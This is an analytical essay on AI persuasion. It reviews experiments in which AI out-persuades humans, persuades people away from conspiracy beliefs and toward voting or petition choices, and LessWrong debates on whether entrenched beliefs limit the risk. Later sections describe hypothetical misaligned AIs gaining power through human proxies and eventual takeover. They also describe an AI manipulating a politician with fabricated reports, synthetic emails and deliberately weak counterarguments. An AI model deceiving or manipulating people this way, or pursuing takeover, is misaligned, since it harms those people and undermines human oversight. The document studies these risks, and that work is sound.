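Testing Altman's claim requires comparing AI with people doing the same task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders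 earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's lead was small when the persuader argued for the correct answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it argued for a wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). People working alone got 70% of the questions right, while people Claude was misleading got 55% right.

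Claude's advantage started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each quiz question, mainly because people became harder to deceive. After quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude dropped from about 73% to 60%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This gives some support to Burtell and Woodside's point about distrust, although people seemed to be reacting to Claude's bad advice rather than to an AI label, since nobody had told them whether they were talking to a machine. A second model, DeepSeek v3, clearly beat the earlier human persuaders only when it was deceiving people.

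The human persuaders in that study were ordinary members of the public, so beating them doesn't make an AI superhuman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger persuaders. Its elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The team also recruited the best performers from an online persuasion tournament and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

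| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters did not improve significantly after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies outperformed the AI, and the team estimates that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of doing so. In typed political conversations between strangers, AI has therefore passed Burtell and Woodside's 99% mark.

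The AI was more persuasive than the debaters largely because it wrote more. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

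The AI also persuaded people to act. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Clark calls the results definitive. That seems right for text chats with strangers, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and nobody could speak aloud or draw on an existing friendship. The best human persuaders might do better with those advantages.

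### Would mathematics fall first?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI wouldn't need to surpass history's most powerful people, because it could do what they did by picking human proxies and helping them take over a country. A commenter objected that even this might come late, because evolution has made humans very good at persuasion, which has long helped people have children, but not at mathematics. The commenter therefore expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers long before it became superhuman at persuasion, unless AI was already improving itself at a runaway pace.

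The commenter wasn't sure, since language models were already writing good legal arguments and changing minds on a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. Someone replied that people on such a forum have chosen to take part in reasoned debate. The commenter agreed, and thought the models' skills were quite different from those Charles Manson used to build a cult.

The evolutionary argument is reasonable but doesn't settle much on its own. Evolution also shaped people to talk, and language models learned to do that by imitating text. And evolution presumably honed persuasion in person, among people who mostly knew each other. The 2026 experiments fit this fairly well, because AI tied with trained humans when it had to write at their pace and won when it could write faster than any human can. The second result matters more in practice, since people who want to persuade others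 have no reason to slow an AI down.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could simulate its target and test arguments on the simulation, which would push r towards 1 in the formula for choosing among drafts. Nobody has shown that AI can simulate an individual that well. Hackenburg and colleagues found only a tiny benefit from personal information, which suggests that AI couldn't do this in 2025.

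In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This bears out the prediction that AI would excel at mathematics early. It doesn't refute Altman's forecast, which compared persuasion with general intelligence, not mathematics. If anything, the proofs make his forecast more believable, because they show that AI can surpass people in one field while lagging behind them in others.

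They don't show that persuasion will be one of those fields. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas and learn from the ones that work. Checking whether someone has really changed their mind is much harder. An AI trained on what people say straight after a conversation would learn to produce an effect that had mostly disappeared within a year in the 2026 experiments.

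The order also depends on what counts as superhuman. If it means beating experts in a text chat, AI was superhuman at persuasion by May 2026, before the most famous of that year's proofs and before general superintelligence. Altman was right in that sense, and the commenter was wrong to expect a long wait. If it means matching Manson or a great political leader, superhuman mathematics clearly came first, and nobody knows whether persuasion or general superintelligence will come next.

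The order matters more if the gap between superhuman persuasion and general superintelligence is long. Barnes expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread through society and change what people believe. If general superintelligence arrives before that happens, persuasion will be only one of its many tools for gaining power.

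## Whether entrenched beliefs limit the risk

Altman and his critics disagree about when superhuman persuasion will arrive, but some sceptics doubt that it is possible at all. They point to entrenched beliefs, which people have held firmly for a long time, often because their identity, group or interests depend on them. If even the cleverest speaker can't change these beliefs, a misaligned AI will have to gain power by some means other than persuasion.

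### The sceptical argument

A sceptical post on LessWrong rests on three premises:

1. History offers no clear case of extraordinary persuasion. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, never repeatedly in different political environments, so timing may explain their success better than talent does.
2. People who don't want to change their minds rarely do. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low bar they succeed by finding the right audience and making many attempts.
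3. Persuasion has a low skill ceiling, a point beyond which extra ability stops helping. Tic-tac-toe has a very low ceiling and chess a very high one. High ceilings are rare, the author thinks, and typically require clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Social life is noisy, and people push back.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the first two describe human persuaders, whom an AI might surpass. A low ceiling on persuasion would limit an AI too.

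The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". He is very probably right, but his claim covers only ten words and a very extreme request. It leaves open what an AI could do with a month of conversation and a smaller request.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance decides part of the outcome, that no skill can remove this "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to the limit. They also criticise earlier tests in which people only said whether they believed a claim, or gave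 up a £20 bonus to charity, because neither resembles getting someone to do something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction needs to be more precise, since they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. This uncertainty is a problem because much of AI's advantage over champion debaters came from writing faster.

### How high is the ceiling?

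Commenters on the sceptical post cited Lyndon Johnson as a politician with extraordinary talent. In another LessWrong discussion, a believer in superhuman persuasion argued that no single salesman, politician or cult leader can persuade everyone, but most people are susceptible to someone. On this view, an AI that combined all their abilities could persuade most people, even if it used only abilities that some human already has. This is a good reply to the first premise, although it assumes that the AI can work out who is susceptible to what.

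On the third premise, a commenter argued that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among the very best, which suggests that most ceilings are high. The sceptic answered that the correlation isn't that strong and differs between fields, and that greater intelligence still helps where outcomes are hard to predict, but with quickly diminishing returns.

The contest with debaters provides some evidence for both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of persuaders within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and that the best individual shifted opinions by 9.9 points. Talent seems to matter much less among human persuaders than among chess players, as the sceptic would expect. But the AI averaged 13.9 points, so the humans were not close to any limit on what typed conversation can achieve.

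### One person or a crowd

Another commenter agreed with the sceptic about persuading crowds but not about persuading individuals. A message written for everyone can exploit only a few broad facts about a population, so skill can add little. But individuals leave a great deal of personal data online, and the commenter guessed that someone with enough of it could persuade you better than you could persuade yourself.

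The commenter also pointed to inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman prefers a beach holiday to a city break, a city break to a walking tour, and a walking tour to a beach holiday. Whichever she has booked, a travel agent can charge her a small fee to switch to one she likes better. After three switches she is back to her original booking and has paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it works without changing any of her beliefs. But it is a poor model for larger manipulation, because most people would notice the circle, and an inconsistency doesn't let the agent lead her to whatever conclusion he chooses.

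The evidence on personal data gives this reply little support. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and personal information added very little in the British experiments of the same year. But survey experiments can't easily give an AI years of someone's private messages, so the stronger version of the idea remains untested.

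A third commenter took almost the opposite view, arguing that mass persuasion obviously exists, because people who adopt a norm then enforce and spread it. The commenter said cults and con artists show that overpowering one particular person is unreliable. But an AI only slightly more reliable than the best human persuader for each target could work on much of a community at once, and the converts would then pressure everyone else. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, likewise suggest that the main risk may lie in scale, speed and coordination rather than the persuasiveness of any single message.

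Some arithmetic shows how small effects add up. Suppose an AI reaches a fraction q of the voters in a two-candidate election and moves a fraction p of those it reaches from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so

change in margin = 2 × p × q

If the AI reaches 30% of voters and persuades 2% of them to switch candidates, the margin changes by 1.2 percentage points, which would decide a close election. A rival campaign with an equally good AI could cancel the effect. Reaching 30% of voters is also the hard part, since participants in these experiments were paid to sit through a long conversation.

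### Experiments on firm beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a good test of the second premise. Psychologists have often assumed that brief corrections can't change these beliefs for long, because believers distrust official sources and can explain away any objection.

In 2024, three researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, unusually large effects for this kind of work. The researchers followed participants for up to two months and called the reduction durable.

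*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments by the same team, with 2,193 American adults, to find out why the method works. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among people who discussed their theory with the AI, and by only 1.4 points among people who discussed an irrelevant topic, such as cats and dogs. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, about 23% of the first group ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the second. The drop in the first experiment was smaller, at about 11 points.

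The typical participant therefore became less sure but still believed. This refutes the claim that firm believers can't be swayed at all, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that most of them won't give up their belief in one session.

Entrenchment mattered less than the sceptics would predict. In the first experiment, people who considered their theory very or extremely important to their worldview still moved by 8 points when the AI used evidence. In the second, among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, the AI reduced it by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect.

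Facts made the biggest difference. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI was arguing for the truth, and no human debunker could know the counterevidence for every theory a participant might name. This falls short of a general ability to instill any belief the AI chooses. But that is little reassurance, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

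DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people think it is biased against their party. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued against it for three rounds. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 0.86 after this warning and by 1.20 without it. The warning also reduced the share of participants who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so the sceptic is right that people resist a persuader they think is hostile, but the AI still had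 72% of the effect it had without the warning.

Voting preferences are harder to shift with a decisive fact. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even just before the 2024 contest between Trump and Harris. According to the paper's abstract, the effects were larger than those typical of video advertisements. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to a real campaign.

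*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment on the American election, in which nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking to an AI, though people can reduce their support without changing their vote. On policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders.

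Much of this effect wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. According to a summary of the voter study, about a third remained after more than a month. The effect in the contest with debaters had mostly faded by its later follow-up. Corrections of factual errors may last longer. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), two months after an AI talked people through a misconception, they still rated it about 20 points lower than people who had had a neutral AI conversation. A plausible explanation is that friends, news and advertisements push voters back to their original views, while few people keep arguing for a misconception about science.

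None of these experiments tried to turn a devout believer against her religion or a party activist against her party, and most involved a single conversation. Whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate is an open question, and it matters because many people now talk to AI every day.

### Acting without a change of mind

An AI may be able to get someone's help without changing her beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates. A roughly seven-minute conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in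 the second.

How much a version of the AI changed people's opinions was not significantly correlated with how many signatures it got (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but had not got round to signing.

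The sceptical premises barely apply to this kind of influence, because it doesn't change the person's belief. But signing a petition takes little effort and fits the signer's own views, so the result doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. The 2026 donation experiment, in which AI outperformed professional canvassers, doesn't test it either, because people often give to charity willingly and the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

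*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to the two researchers, nevertheless says events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, usually beat humans in one-to-one debates, but this is another test in which the listener had nothing at stake. It also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, at least one of them after weeks of conversation. These cases are much more relevant to the prediction, and they are a reason not to rely on Caplan's ten words. But they don't show to what extent the chatbots caused the deaths, or that a trained human would have had less influence. The prediction has not been refuted, mainly because no ethical experiment could test it directly.

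### Choosing easier targets

The sceptic remarked that salespeople succeed by finding the right audience and making many attempts, a method that suits AI very well. The LessWrong post that recommended human proxies builds on the same idea. Its author was debating a friend who thought that society resists takeovers in a way software doesn't, because people notice when something strange is happening and adapt, whereas a hacked computer stays hacked. The author answered that dictators have taken power anyway and held it for life, and that an AI could support many would-be leaders, drop the ones who failed, and wait for a crisis, as Lenin waited for a war.

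The appeal of many attempts is easy to calculate. If each of k proxies has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 100 proxies each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Independence is a generous assumption, because proxies in the same country would compete with one another, and exposing one would put everybody on guard against the rest. This is the friend's objection, which the calculation doesn't answer.

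The author concedes that religions rarely grow by converting adults, who already have competing beliefs. But an AI wouldn't need to persuade most adults. It could begin with people who are already attached to chatbots, or with the head of an AI company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. Persuading the head of a company would take only one success, but that person has expert colleagues and good reason to be suspicious.

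A commenter imagined a more modest scenario in which a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, wins the affection of several talented people and helps them work together on its behalf. The same commenter noticed that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful seemed surprisingly resistant to falling for a chatbot. Another asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and take over once it no longer needed people.

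### An adviser people already trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another LessWrong post, argues against picturing AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. Its author imagines a busy politician who has come to depend on AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. The AI is misaligned and aims to make her distrust a longtime aide.

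The AI tells her that the aide is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank report fabricated by AI purports to show that his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find. She believes the AI because of all this, and because she remembers dismissing its warning about an infrastructure bill, after which her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

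The AI never asks her to give up her party, her religion or her opinion of herself. The author doesn't think it could convince her that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts an AI would ever need to.

The post responds to the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly by arguing that they are already adopting it. In January 2026, the American defence secretary announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that people are stubborn when they have an incentive to disbelieve something. The post argues that the incentives will mostly favour believing AI, because people who doubt an adviser that is nearly always right will usually be worse off, and politicians who check everything will lose to rivals who don't.

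The last objection is that someone will expose the lie. The author replies that tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, despite attempts to correct them, and that the AI would choose much of what the politician reads. A competing AI might expose the lie, but only if it had both a motive and an opportunity. This reply is the least convincing of the three, because the aide can defend himself to the politician in person, and the plot works only if nobody traces the evidence back to the same AI. The author's suggestions, such as using AIs with conflicting goals and denying them a shared memory across government, would make such coordination harder.

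One commenter compared the AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field but have not destroyed any democracies. The commenter thought the real problem was the temptation to defer to a very competent AI, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The author replied that human advisers could rarely influence many decision makers besides those they advised, and that politicians used to do most of the important thinking themselves.

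The commenter has a point about the word. Under Carroll and colleagues' definitions this is manipulation, since the politician doesn't know that the AI is trying to turn her against her aide. Her entrenched beliefs don't protect her, because the AI never challenges them. She would be safer with some sources of information that the AI doesn't control.
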